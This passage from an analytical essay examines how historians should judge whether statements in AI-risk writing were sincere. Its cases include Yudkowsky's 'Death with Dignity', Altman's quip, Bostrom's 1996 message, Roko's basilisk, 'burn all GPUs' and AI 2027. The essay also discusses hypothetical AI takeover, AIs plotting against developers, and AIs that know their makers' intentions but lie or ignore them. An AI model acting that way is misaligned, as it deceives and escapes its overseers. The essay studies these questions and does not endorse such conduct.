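Bensinger then posted a long comment that he said Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had both endorsed. He said the post accurately and honestly described how pessimistic Yudkowsky was, and recommended a way of thinking that Yudkowsky himself had found motivating. According to Bensinger, only the title and the April Fools answer were jokes, the title because thinking that doom is likely isn't a strategy, and the answer because it pretended that everything else was a joke. He denied that the post was a preview of something Yudkowsky might say later. He agreed that "0%" was not literal, but said that Yudkowsky always writes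 colloquially and that the date had nothing to do with it.

He also went through several things that readers might have taken the title to mean:

| Possible reading of the title | Bensinger's answer |
|---|---|
| A plurality of MIRI's research leaders, weighted by their say in decisions, think success is very unlikely | True |
| Everyone on the research team puts the chance of success below about 5% | False |
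| MIRI will require its researchers to think in terms of death with dignity | False |
| MIRI has given up on reducing the risk from AI | False |
| MIRI will refuse to become more optimistic if the situation improves | False |

Bensinger had figures for the claim about the whole research team. Five MIRI researchers had answered his 2021 survey, and they put the probability of a badly diminished future caused by AI systems not doing what was intended at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Two of the five were about as gloomy as the post, but the other three saw roughly a 30% chance of avoiding that outcome. Five volunteers are too few to show what MIRI's researchers thought on average, but their answers do show that the researchers weren't unanimous. The exception would be if all three had become far more pessimistic within a year, and Bensinger didn't think views had moved much. A historian who quoted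 the post as evidence of what "MIRI" believed would therefore be wrong about some of the people who worked there.

Bensinger ran MIRI's communications, so he had a reason to limit the damage, and the easiest way would have been to call the whole thing a joke. Instead he confirmed the alarming part and withdrew only what the title implied about the organisation. His explanation deserves more trust than a complete dismissal would have, because it left him with something awkward to defend.

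### The same phrase in earnest

A historian could have worked out most of this without Bensinger, from what Yudkowsky had already written. In a chat log that MIRI published in November 2021, more than four months before the April post, an anonymous participant asked him what he would have researchers work on if he could decide for all of them. Yudkowsky said he didn't know. The situation looked incredibly grim to him, and he saw no way out through hard work alone. They could still hope for a miracle, meaning that his picture of the problem was wrong in some respect, and the way to prepare for one was probably "Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline", where the "mainline" is the course of events he thought most likely. This direct answer to a serious question already contained the central argument of the April post.

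*Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity*, an unsigned collection of quotations, has more examples from conversations that MIRI published between November 2021 and March 2022. In one, Yudkowsky ranks ways developers might mishandle an AI that is plotting against them. He says it is undignified for them to train the AI on cases they should have kept back for testing, and even less dignified to see it misbehave in the test and carry on. He also cites a "Law of Even Less Dignified Failure".

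Repeating a phrase often adds little evidence that the writer believes it, because people reuse their own jokes, as with Dana's paperclips line. "Dignity" was plainly a running gallows joke for Yudkowsky. But in the chat logs he used it to answer colleagues' questions about what AI developers would do, and he gave his reasons. If he was only pretending to hold the view, he was deceiving people he worked with for months.

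He set out those reasons at length two months after the April post, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). His minimum estimate of what a powerful AI could do if it didn't care whether people lived was that it would get access to the internet, email DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, and persuade someone to mix the results into the beginnings of a microscopic factory. He also made clear, in a qualification that is easy to miss in "Death with Dignity", that he was not claiming any of the difficulties were impossible to overcome given a hundred years to work on them. One commenter on the April post had already read a private draft listing his arguments for doom, and another reader later confirmed that it became *AGI Ruin*, so a draft of the sober version existed before the April Fools' post came out.

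Yudkowsky repeated the warning in a 2023 article in Time. The philosopher Émile Torres quotes him as writing that if anyone builds superhuman AI under anything like current circumstances, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". MIRI later announced a new strategy in a mission and strategy update, which it recapped in its April newsletter (MIRI 2024). It had grown "increasingly pessimistic" that humanity would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt work on the most advanced systems, so it was making public communication and policy its top priority. The update came about two years too late to show what anyone at MIRI thought in 2022, but it fits Bensinger's statement that the organisation hadn't given up.

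Readers can work out what Yudkowsky meant in his post for three reasons. The argument is intact without the jokes, he had made the same argument seriously elsewhere, and he approved an explanation of the post while people were still disputing its meaning. Altman's quip and Bostrom's message meet these criteria less well.

### Altman's quip

In June 2015 Altman, then president of the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, said in an on-stage conversation at an Airbnb engineering conference that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime people would create great companies with serious machine learning. Airbnb recorded the conversation on video, so we don't have to rely on a reporter's memory, as we do for Yudkowsky's 99.5%. Articles often leave out "sort of" and the mention of machine learning, which makes a slightly rambling aside sound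 like an epigram.

The recording dates from June, when Altman was an investor talking about other people's start-ups. He co-founded OpenAI that December, but people often quote the line as though he already ran an AI company and was shrugging off human extinction.

The joke is a single sentence, with no serious part to separate out, but Altman wrote seriously about the subject on his blog the same year. In a passage that Torres quotes, he called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He added that some other dangers, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everybody.

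Both statements contain "probably", but they make different claims. In the blog post, Altman was ranking threats. Someone who thought AI had a 4% chance of wiping out humanity, and that nothing else had more than a 1% chance, could sincerely have written that sentence. The same person could only have said the conference line as a joke, because taken literally it puts the chance above 50%. The blog post confirms that Altman took the danger seriously in 2015, but not that he thought the chance was that high.

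If joking isn't asserting, then Altman wasn't vouching for those odds, and he wasn't lying if he privately thought they were 4%. By the same reasoning, nobody can fairly quote him as having asserted them. The joke does depend on him and his audience having heard that AI might end the world, and on their finding it funny that an investor would look forward to the returns anyway. He may still have been partly serious, since, as Marsili points out, insincerity comes in degrees when a speaker is uncertain. People often half-joke about an outcome they think is unlikely but can't dismiss.

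An investor who put the chance of extinction at 5% seems about as likely to make this joke as one who put it at 60%, so the joke is almost no evidence for one estimate over the other. It is better evidence that Altman had thought about the danger, but his blog post already shows that, and he had time to choose his words there. A critic who wants to show that he went on to build AI knowing it might be catastrophic should quote the blog post.

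We can't tell from the recording whether he cared, though some people quote the line to show that he didn't. The sentence works equally well as the boast of a man who puts companies first and as a joke about such men, himself included. In 2023 he told an interviewer that the worst case for AI was "lights out for all of us", and he signed a public statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. In both of these serious settings he repeated the danger, but without the "probably". Both statements also came eight years later, after he had spent most of that time running OpenAI, so they are weak evidence of the odds he had in mind on stage at Airbnb.

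### Bostrom's 1996 message

In August 1996, members of the Extropians list were discussing whether to worry about offending people. Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student, wrote that he had always liked an uncompromisingly objective way of speaking, and that a repugnant statement appealed to him all the more if it was logically correct. As an example, he wrote a short sentence claiming, in insulting terms, that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He said he liked the sentence and thought it was true.

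He went on to explain that, from what he had read, he thought Black people probably had a lower average IQ than humanity in general, though he might be wrong about the facts. He denied that he disliked Black people or thought it fair to treat them badly. He said most people would instead hear the sentence as a declaration of hatred, which he wrote out using a racial slur. He concluded that many people on the list would like this kind of bluntness but people elsewhere would like it less, and that anyone who practised it should expect to suffer for it.

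Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who says that "rat" has three letters is mentioning the word, not talking about rodents. Bostrom only mentioned the declaration of hatred. He presented it as what his listeners would imagine he meant, in order to say that he didn't mean it. A critic who quotes those words as his opinion has misread him. Mentioning a slur can still hurt people, so the distinction doesn't show that he was right to write it out.

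The sentence about intelligence is different because Bostrom gave it as an example of blunt speech and also said he thought it was true. Defenders of the message have tended to stress its use as an example. They describe the message as a clumsy point about communication, made by a young man on a small list where people enjoyed being provocative. His colleague Anders Sandberg argued that it had become more offensive as norms changed. These points may help explain why Bostrom wrote as he did, but he still endorsed the sentence.

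Bostrom's argument depended on his believing the sentence. He was giving advice about how to tell people offensive truths, and he had said that repugnant statements appealed to him on condition that they were correct. A sentence he thought was false, or had no opinion about, would not have been an example of this. He could mean to shock his readers and also mean what he said. To show that a provocation was insincere, we would need some sign that the author was putting on a view, such as a premise borrowed from another person or a conclusion too absurd for anyone to hold, and his message has neither.

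Bostrom's wish to provoke may have affected how strongly he stated his view. He chose the insulting wording for effect. The explanation that follows is milder and a better guide to how confident he was, since he says "probable" and admits that he could be mistaken. A historian can fairly say that in 1996 he thought it probable that Black people had a lower average IQ than humanity in general, but not that he was certain of it or only exploring the idea. He gave no cause for the supposed difference, so the message does not state a genetic theory.

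Bostrom published an apology in January 2023, after hearing that someone was searching the old archives for embarrassing material. It treats the parts of the message unevenly:

| Part of the message | What he did with it in 1996 | What he wrote about it in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The insulting sentence about intelligence | Gave it as an example and called it true | Repudiated it along with the rest of the message |
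| The claim about average IQ | Put it forward as probable | Repudiated the whole message, but did not discuss this claim separately |
| The sentence containing the slur | Attributed it to listeners | Called his use of the slur repulsive |
| The liking for provocative speech | Endorsed it, with a warning | Said that it had a place, but not like this |

He also wrote that the message did not accurately represent his views, "then or now". That is hard to reconcile with the message itself, in which he said he thought the sentence was true. He may have meant his attitude to Black people in general, which the message does misrepresent if we believe his denial of dislike. Or he may have come to remember the message as more of a pose than it was. The message is better evidence of what he believed in August 1996 than the apology, which he wrote 26 years later and under threat of exposure, when he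 had strong reason to distance himself from the message.

Critics focused on what the apology left out. Bostrom wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care leads to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in cognitive capacity, and that this was deeply unfair. He said he was no expert on whether genes also contribute to differences between groups and would leave that debate to others. Many readers took this to mean he still held some version of the old opinion. His defenders replied that a scholar shouldn't have to take a position on a field outside his own, and that he had repudiated the entire message.

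Silence can count as a statement when a convention gives it a meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* mentions Eric Luis Meza, a prospective juror in California who failed to raise his hand in response to questions. The court took this as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury. Everyone in that courtroom understood that keeping your hand down meant no. Apologies have no such convention, so we can't treat a missing retraction as a renewed claim, though it is still some evidence. If Bostrom had come to think the claim about averages was false, he would have had a strong motive to say so, and he did not. But someone who believed that deprivation had lowered average test scores might also have left out a retraction, because they would still think the claim was true, just that it showed nothing about anyone's inborn ability. The omission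 is therefore stronger evidence about whether he still believed in a difference than about what he thought had caused it.

According to a note Bostrom later added to the apology, a University of Oxford investigation concluded that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. Those findings are about him in 2023, and the archive still contains the sentence he called true in 1996.

Looking for the same claim in Bostrom's serious work doesn't help much here. Critics have pointed to his 2002 paper on existential risks, which briefly considers the possibility that humanity might become less intelligent because cleverer people have fewer children. That shows an interest in heredity and intelligence, but it isn't a claim about race, so it doesn't confirm the earlier statement.

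A prompt clarification might be better evidence. Bensinger's comment was so useful because he specified which parts of Yudkowsky's post to take back and which to keep. In 2023 Bostrom said that he had apologised to the list within 24 hours of sending his message. If he withdrew only the slur in that apology, the case that he meant the claim about IQ is stronger. If he also withdrew the claim, he held the opinion less firmly than his message suggests. Anyone writing about his beliefs in 1996 should therefore read the apology before quoting the original message.

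## Thought experiments, arguments and scenarios

A person can argue seriously and at length for a conclusion they don't believe. A good deal of writing about AI risk is like this, and so are some academic papers. Philosophers have debated since 2019 whether authors may publish claims they don't believe.

### Publishing without belief

The philosopher Alexandra Plakias, in *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust*, argues that no norm requires philosophers to believe what they publish. Her original examples included a philosopher who defends a view he thinks is false, without saying so, and a graduate student whose argument rests on experiments she has come to doubt. If journals required belief, Plakias says, they would favour overconfident authors over those who take disagreement as a reason to doubt themselves. A newer example is Rayna, an insecure student who publishes a dissertation chapter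 because her adviser suggests it. Critics attack the chapter and her confidence drops further, but she keeps defending it because her new job depends on it. A historian who saw only Rayna's publications would think she was sure of her thesis.

In *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, Buckwalter argues instead that authors should believe their main claims and the evidence they report. They need not believe premises they assume in order to refute them, or the "if" part of a conditional. This norm lets readers presume that authors are sincere, which they need to do because they can't check most of what goes on in a laboratory or an archive. Buckwalter would still let a philosopher who doubts a view publish on it, as long as he claimed only what he believed, for instance that one objection to the view fails.

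A forum post criticizing a popular argument that AI is safe shows that the writer thinks the argument is bad. The writer may still think AI is safe for some other reason.

Fleisher, in *Endorsement and Assertion*, takes a position in between. Researchers need strong grounds when they report a result or describe a colleague's view, because other people rely on what they say. But when they argue for a theory that their field still disputes, they are inviting people to attack it, so they can properly assert it without believing it outright. Fleisher's example is the Oxford biologist Greger Larson, who wrote with colleagues that genetic and archaeological evidence "reveal" that dogs were domesticated twice. Larson went on defending the theory in papers and interviews. Asked how confident he was, he said that if he was being bold he would call it "a 7 out of 10". So someone who is only about 70%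 confident can make flat assertions like those discussed earlier in connection with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, even in a scientific paper.

Işık Sarıhan objects mainly to authors hiding their doubts. According to Basu's account of the objection in *Against Publishing Without Belief*, an author who doesn't believe a conclusion presumably has a reason, and hiding a reason that bears on the argument withholds evidence from readers. Sarıhan makes exceptions for authors who can't say why they are unconvinced and for those who doubt all philosophical conclusions equally. Plakias replies that referees judge papers without knowing who wrote them, so an argument has to succeed on the basis of what is written. That reply is fair if the reader wants to know whether the argument works, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know what the author thought, because that reader needs the missing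 doubts.

This debate is about what authors ought to do, and the two sides hardly differ on what authors actually do. Plakias grants that philosophers probably believe the views they defend in print, although she gives no figures. A historian can therefore start by assuming that an author believes the main claim of a long essay, provided the author argues for it in their own voice, and should need some evidence to drop that assumption. Permission to defend a claim without believing it is not evidence that the author didn't believe it.

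Plakias also mentions research on "advocacy bias", which suggests that people who have to defend a position become more convinced of it. If so, writing an essay may cause its author's belief, so the essay doesn't show that the author held the belief before writing it.

The default assumption that writers believe what they argue is weaker for forum comments than for papers. Few people would spend months on a paper they thought was wrong, and Buckwalter points out that researchers usually choose subjects that matter to them. A comment takes five minutes, and people write many of them just to see whether an argument works. The assumption also doesn't hold when somebody else chose the position, as in the assigned-essay experiments. It is strongest for a long, serious statement of the author's own case, such as Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*.

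Even a careful author may be less confident in private than in print. In 1907 and 1908 the physicist William Henry Bragg published articles claiming that gamma rays and X-rays might be, or even "almost surely" were, made of matter. In his letters from around that time he said only that this seemed the best model anyone could yet devise, and that he had "no right to claim more". Philosophers who reject the belief norm cite Bragg as a scientist who did good work without believing his conclusion. Buckwalter thinks Bragg was acknowledging the norm, because Bragg hedged at least some of his published claims. Either way, a historian who had only the words "almost surely" would probably overestimate Bragg's confidence.

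### Labels, steelmen and devil's advocates

Basu proposes that journals let authors mark whether they guarantee the claims in a paper or are only contributing an argument. Bloggers had already been doing something similar for more than a decade, using the epistemic status labels that the EA Forum's moderators recommend.

The practice of labelling essays by how much the author believes them goes back to a blogger called muflax. On a page called *Epistemic State*, last modified in September 2011, muflax explained having changed some opinions and wanting to keep the old essays without readers thinking they still expressed the author's views. The labels therefore recorded what muflax believed when adding or revising them, which could be years after writing the essay. A historian who finds "not believed" at the top of a muflax essay can't conclude that muflax disbelieved it when writing it.

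The essayist Gwern Branwen borrowed the idea and added a scale of probability words from intelligence analysis, much like Sherman Kent's, and a "log" tag for pages that only document something. The blogger Scott Alexander then replaced the fixed categories with a sentence in his own words. This history comes from a user called quanticle, who was commenting on a proposal by Raemon (2018), in *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*, to build the label into LessWrong. Quanticle complained that by then many bloggers were using the label to be witty, and that readers could usually ignore it safely. The line "Epistemic status: …hang on a second," which opens the EA Forum's explainer, *Epistemic status*, is a joke of this kind.

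By one definition, an epistemic status label covers how confident the author is, how much reputation they would stake on the post, and what tests the thesis has passed. A single label can obscure the differences between these, since an author might be 90% confident of something nobody has tested and describe it as "speculative". Other labels describe effort. One blogger admits in *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing* to having started using labels to publish half-baked ideas that would otherwise have felt too uncomfortable to share. Some posts may therefore exist only because the author could label them, and we shouldn't assume that the same author's unlabelled posts are equally tentative.

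A writer may also be unsure of the claims in an unlabelled post. Raemon was partly responding to a recent essay in which the blogger Sarah Constantin had sounded surer than she was. When readers complained, she said she found it harder to think while adjusting her wording to seem modest enough.

A missing label is stronger evidence that a post is sincere in venues where labels were common. Suppose 20 of an author's 100 posts are explorations and 80 are sincere arguments. If the author labels half of the explorations and a tenth of the sincere posts, 10 explorations and 72 sincere posts have no label. An unlabelled post has a 12% chance of being an exploration, compared with 20% for all posts. If the author labels only one exploration in twenty and none of the sincere posts, the chance is still 19%. For posts written before 2011, a missing label isn't evidence either way, because the custom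 didn't exist.

Two other markers apply to individual arguments rather than whole posts. To "steelman" a position is to state the strongest version of it, usually before disagreeing with it. A devil's advocate argues for a position they don't hold, to test it. Both can be persuasive, and both are easy to misquote, because writers often say what they are doing only once, at the top, several paragraphs before the quotable sentence. Steelmanning can also mislead us about what the opponent believed. If Dana improves on a sceptic's argument before answering it, the improved version is evidence of what Dana thinks is the best case against her, but the sceptic may never have thought of it.

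### Answering an argument and attributing it

Critics need to be clear about whether they are discussing an argument or what its writer believes. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote a series of posts arguing against the idea that any sufficiently intelligent AI must behave as if it were maximising some fixed measure of value. He linked to Yudkowsky's essays as the best explanation of that idea. In a later LessWrong thread, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who often writes about AI risk, told Shah he had misunderstood Yudkowsky. Shah replied that linking to someone's essays as the best account of a view is different from claiming that they believe it.

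Shah was right about that. A critic can answer an argument that nobody holds, as long as they state it well, but they need evidence about Yudkowsky to attribute it to him. Shah also admitted, though, that he did think Yudkowsky held the view, and said he would bet on his reading at even odds. The reply was that debunking a common belief is fine, but that critics should be careful about attributing errors to researchers in a technical field, because outsiders judge them largely by reputation.

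The thread also included Yudkowsky's 75% probability for the claim that any AI powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have been through strong, general "optimization pressures". Shah said that on his own reading of those words he would have given 95% or more, so he didn't know what Yudkowsky meant by them. He decided not to spend more time working out what Yudkowsky believed, which was reasonable because his argument didn't depend on it. A historian who stopped there would have to leave out any claim about what Yudkowsky believed on this point.

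### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko published an argument about a plan of Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky had suggested building an AI that would do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. Roko reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Such an AI would want people to have created it as early as possible, because it could prevent so much harm.
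2. It might therefore commit itself to punishing people who had known about the danger from AI but hadn't given all their spare income to reducing it.
3. Normally a threat like this would be pointless, since punishing people later can't change what they gave earlier. But Yudkowsky had proposed a decision theory in which two agents who can predict each other may cooperate without ever meeting, and Roko thought that the same reasoning would allow blackmail.
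4. The people most exposed would be those who had thought the argument through, because they came closest to predicting the AI.

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind. When another user objected that threats of torture would send a mob with pitchforks to Yudkowsky's institute, Roko replied that he sided with the mob.

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and told him in capital letters not to think about blackmailing superintelligences in enough detail to give them a motive. He then deleted the post and its comments, and banned the subject for about five years. According to the Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, a few months later an anonymous editor of RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, described LessWrong's users as hiding from a terrible idea and added, "Yes they really do believe that." In 2014 Slate wrote that at least some LessWrong members accepted all the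 premises. RationalWiki's editors also got the direction of the argument wrong, thinking Roko had been promoting Yudkowsky's plan. In July 2026 West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* quoted Carl Brown, of Internet of Bugs, who calls the basilisk a "belief" from Yudkowsky's website but acknowledges that some people say they don't believe any version of it.

Most of the LessWrong users who commented had rejected the argument, pointing out that once the AI existed, it would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. But Yudkowsky had deleted their comments with the post, so the ban looked like evidence that people believed in the basilisk, and readers could no longer see the best evidence that they didn't. Gwern reported that only a few users seemed to take it very seriously. At least one probably did, since Roko had written that somebody at the institute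 was having nightmares about it.

Yudkowsky later explained on Reddit that it had never occurred to him that Roko's scenario might be right. He was shocked that Roko, believing he had found an idea that would get people tortured, had posted it on the public internet. He also worried that some unknown variant might work, and saw no reason to leave the idea up, since it did nobody any good. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* quotes him as giving "probability ~0" to a friendly AI torturing people who hadn't helped to create it, and as calling the deletion "a huge mistake".

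This explanation came years later, from someone with a reputation to repair, so it needs to be checked against the angry comment itself, which partly supports him. He wrote in 2010 that the right policy was to ignore all such blackmail, and that he doubted whether anyone, possibly including himself, knew enough detail to be in danger. But he also wrote that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive" to do evil, and that it takes a clever person to come up with a genuinely dangerous thought. Readers were right to conclude that he saw some danger, but wrong to think that he or the site's users accepted Roko's argument.

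The deletion is very weak evidence of how likely he thought the danger was. Suppose he thought that a harmful version would be ten million times as bad as losing the post. He would then have had reason to delete the post at any credence above one in ten million, whether he put the danger at one in 100,000 or at 50%. Drastic precautions are generally poor evidence of a high credence when they require little sacrifice and the feared outcome is terrible.

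Some of the confusion comes from jargon. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* reports that Yudkowsky considered the basilisk an information hazard, which it explains as a risk from spreading "(true) information". That follows Bostrom's definition, but it suggests Yudkowsky thought the argument was true. By his own account, he treated it as something that might turn out to be hazardous.

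### "Burn all GPUs"

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that the first people to control a very powerful AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building one that destroys the world. His usual example was to "burn all GPUs", the chips companies use to train AI systems. The AI would design tiny machines to spread across the Earth, find the chips and melt them.

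He said in the same paragraph that he didn't think anyone should do this. Every pivotal act he knew of was politically unacceptable, so he had chosen an example he could honestly disown if it outraged somebody. The example needed slightly more power than the easiest adequate act, and he used it to show roughly how capable the AI would have to be. He added that if the example had been exactly as hard as necessary, it would have been the right answer and he couldn't have denied advocating it. When a reader asked whether a government would have to back the plan, he said that it was unrealistic and that this was why he talked about it.

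A critic who reports that Yudkowsky wanted to destroy the world's computer chips is therefore mistaken. But his stated reason for rejecting that plan was technical, namely that machines operating in the open air all over the planet would be needlessly hard to make safe. He didn't say that it would be wrong to destroy other people's property without their consent, and he said elsewhere that he had in mind an easier act that was also politically unacceptable. So we can fairly attribute to him the belief that somebody would have to do something about as drastic as melting the chips. One reader made an objection that applies whichever act he had in mind, arguing that a lab could take its time and use its first powerful AI to do more safety research, and that talk of such acts encourages a race and makes AI safety researchers sound like supervillains.

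When an author uses a stand-in example, it helps to ask what they would still be claiming if they had used a different one. Here, the chips and the tiny machines could be replaced, but the author would still be claiming that a drastic act is needed.

### "Torture vs. Dust Specks"

In October 2007, Yudkowsky asked readers of Overcoming Bias to choose between two events that wouldn't affect them personally. In one, a person is tortured for fifty years. In the other, each of 3^^^3 people is briefly irritated by a speck of dust in the eye.

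The number 3^^^3 is too large to write out. In this notation, 3^^3 means 3 to the power of 3³, or 3²⁷, which is about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion levels high, with a 3 at every level. The number of atoms in the observable universe, around 10⁸⁰, is negligible by comparison.

Yudkowsky ended the post by saying he thought the answer was obvious, but he didn't say what it was. Many readers thought it was obviously the specks. Robin Hanson chose torture. Yudkowsky then revealed in the comments that he agreed with Hanson, and that he thought people chose the specks mainly because they can't feel how big the number is. He defended the choice in "Circular Altruism" in January 2008. Suppose it is worse to torture a vast number of people for very slightly less than fifty years than to torture one person for fifty. We can repeat the step, each time making the suffering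 a little milder and the number of victims vastly larger, until we reach the specks. Anyone who accepts every step, and agrees that "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, has to accept that the specks are worse than the torture. People who reject the conclusion usually deny that small harms to different people add up in this way.

The post alone doesn't show which answer Yudkowsky favoured, but the comment and the later essay do. Even when the situation in a thought experiment is made up, an answer the author sincerely gives as their own is an endorsement. So it would be wrong to defend Yudkowsky by saying that the post was only a thought experiment.

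In his post "Torture vs. Dust Specks", Yudkowsky endorsed a principle about adding up harms, in a case that could never occur. Some critics have cited the post as a sign that he or his readers would tolerate torture in practice, which is a much bigger claim. The puzzle stipulates that both outcomes are certain and that there are no other consequences, and nobody deciding whether to torture a real person is ever in that position. In October 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that people shouldn't trust themselves to do harm for the greater good, because human brains are too good at finding self-serving reasons for it. That essay is a better guide to how he thought people should act, and it is consistent with his answer to the puzzle.

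### "AI 2027"

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published "AI 2027" with Scott Alexander and three others. It tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, roughly month by month. In early 2027 the company has AI systems that write software better than any human. These speed up its research, and by the end of the year it has superintelligence. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the companies race on and AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other, the leading company slows down and humans keep control.

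Many people took the title "AI 2027" as the authors' forecast of when the scenario would happen. They had some justification, because the authors called the scenario their best guess, said they were aiming for predictive accuracy, and had published separate forecasts to support it. The scenario was much closer to a prediction than Roko's argument or the dust specks.

But 2027 was only the year they thought most likely, and their median dates were later. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, and that of his co-author Eli Lifland was in the early 2030s. The most likely year and the median can differ. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2025, 12% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 14% in 2028, and spreads the other 49% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 37%. The total first passes 50%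 in 2028, so that is the median. Shane Legg's 2009 forecast had the same shape.

By November 2025 Kokotajlo was giving his median as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", and AI 2027 included an added note that 2027 had been its authors' most likely year at publication. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that he had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. His median had moved later by about two years, but a reader who took the title as his forecast would think it had moved by three.

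Readers shouldn't assume that its authors believed the whole story either. If it contained only twenty important events, each with a 90% chance of happening given the ones before, the chance of all twenty would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, and its authors know this. To find out which parts they believed, we have to look at the forecasts they published alongside it. Those give probabilities for individual steps, such as the arrival of the superhuman programmer, so they can be right even if the story about OpenBrain is wrong within its first few months.

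## Two disputes over what Yudkowsky's old posts show

Yudkowsky has been writing about AI in public since the 1990s, and readers of his archive have reached opposite conclusions about what he used to believe. In 2023 people argued about whether the language model GPT-4 had disproved a view he held in 2007. The answer depended on what a few technical terms had meant. In 2022 they had argued about whether his failed forecasts, some of them from when he was about twenty, show that he is habitually overconfident. That depended mostly on how a critic had picked the forecasts.

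### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a particular outcome occurs. If the owner asks for heads and tosses a coin, the coin comes up heads. The owner can also shift the odds without guaranteeing the result. If the machine resets time after 99% of heads and 1% of tails, a fair coin will favour tails by 99 to 1.

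In the story, the owner uses a wheelchair and so can't rescue their elderly mother from a burning building. The Pump can't take instructions in English, so the owner shows it a photograph of her and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the owner had ruled out explosions, the mother might have fallen from a second-storey window and broken her neck.

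Each new rule leaves out something else the owner cares about, such as the mother's health, her state of mind or the family dog. Yudkowsky concluded that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He granted that a finite description of all a person's judgments must exist, but said it wouldn't be short. The only safe genie would share the wisher's values, and nobody would need to tell it what to do.

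The Pump isn't an AI, but early commenters took the essay to be about AI. They had some reason to, because Yudkowsky compared writing the endless list of rules to programming a computer to add by typing in every sum separately, and to giving a chess machine a move for every possible position.

### Barnett's argument

Sixteen years later, many people thought GPT-4 had common sense. Some of them said that Yudkowsky had expected AI to misunderstand human wishes and had turned out to be wrong. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, made a narrower claim, which depends on keeping three achievements apart:

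1. An AI understands human values if it has an accurate picture of them. That may be no use to anyone else, because the AI could lie about what it knows or say nothing.
2. People have specified human values if they have a function they can actually use, which takes a description of any outcome and returns how good it is. MIRI called this the value identification problem.
3. An AI cares about human values if it tries to bring about the outcomes that such a function would rate highly.

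Barnett agreed that MIRI had never thought the hard part was getting an AI to understand human values. He argued that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger had expected it to be hard both to specify those values and to make an AI care about them, and that GPT-4 was evidence that specifying them was easier than they had said. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. In 2023 he thought GPT-4 usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said, and could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a successor whether an outcome was good and treat its answers as an adequate value function, and he offered to bet against anyone who doubted this.

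Most of his evidence came from documents later than the 2007 essay. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky asked why we should expect alignment to be hard, and answered with a fable about programmers who give an AI the wrong objective. In a paper that year, Soares wrote that "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." In a 2017 talk, he described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He said that "as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic". In the same talk, he treated choosing the right objective and getting the AI to pursue it as separate tasks.

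Barnett also quoted a 2010 exchange in which someone wrote that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said. I shall have to try to remember that tagline." Barnett used this in a footnote to support a guess about why MIRI thought specifying values would be hard. The guess was that if AI couldn't understand language until just before it became powerful enough to take over, people would have no time to use its understanding to help with alignment.

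The exchange is weak evidence on its own. Yudkowsky was praising somebody else's joke, and the word "tagline" suggests that he liked the phrasing. Someone who thought language was very hard for computers would be more likely to enjoy the line, but plenty of others would too. We don't have to rely on the joke, though, because Bensinger has said plainly that he and Yudkowsky didn't predict that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. The joke seems to have reflected what Yudkowsky thought about language, but it doesn't mention human values.

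### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had not thought since 1996 that a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. The complexity of wishes mattered to him because all of it would have to get into the AI's preferences, and nobody knew how to put anything there reliably. He compared better predictions to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need bearings but can't be built for other reasons.

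He said that anyone whose close reading showed he once believed otherwise had "arrived at a contradiction" and should start again. He was appealing to the presumption of coherence, which is fair if other documents confirm that he held the belief. MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, does confirm it. The agenda warns that an AI could work out what its makers intended and still not pursue it, much as people don't give up contraception when they learn why evolution made sex pleasurable.

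But the same passage of the agenda supports Barnett, because it says that writing out people's full intentions for a machine is implausible, if not impossible, even for simple tasks. The agenda proposes that AI systems learn human preferences from data, and treats this as an open research problem.

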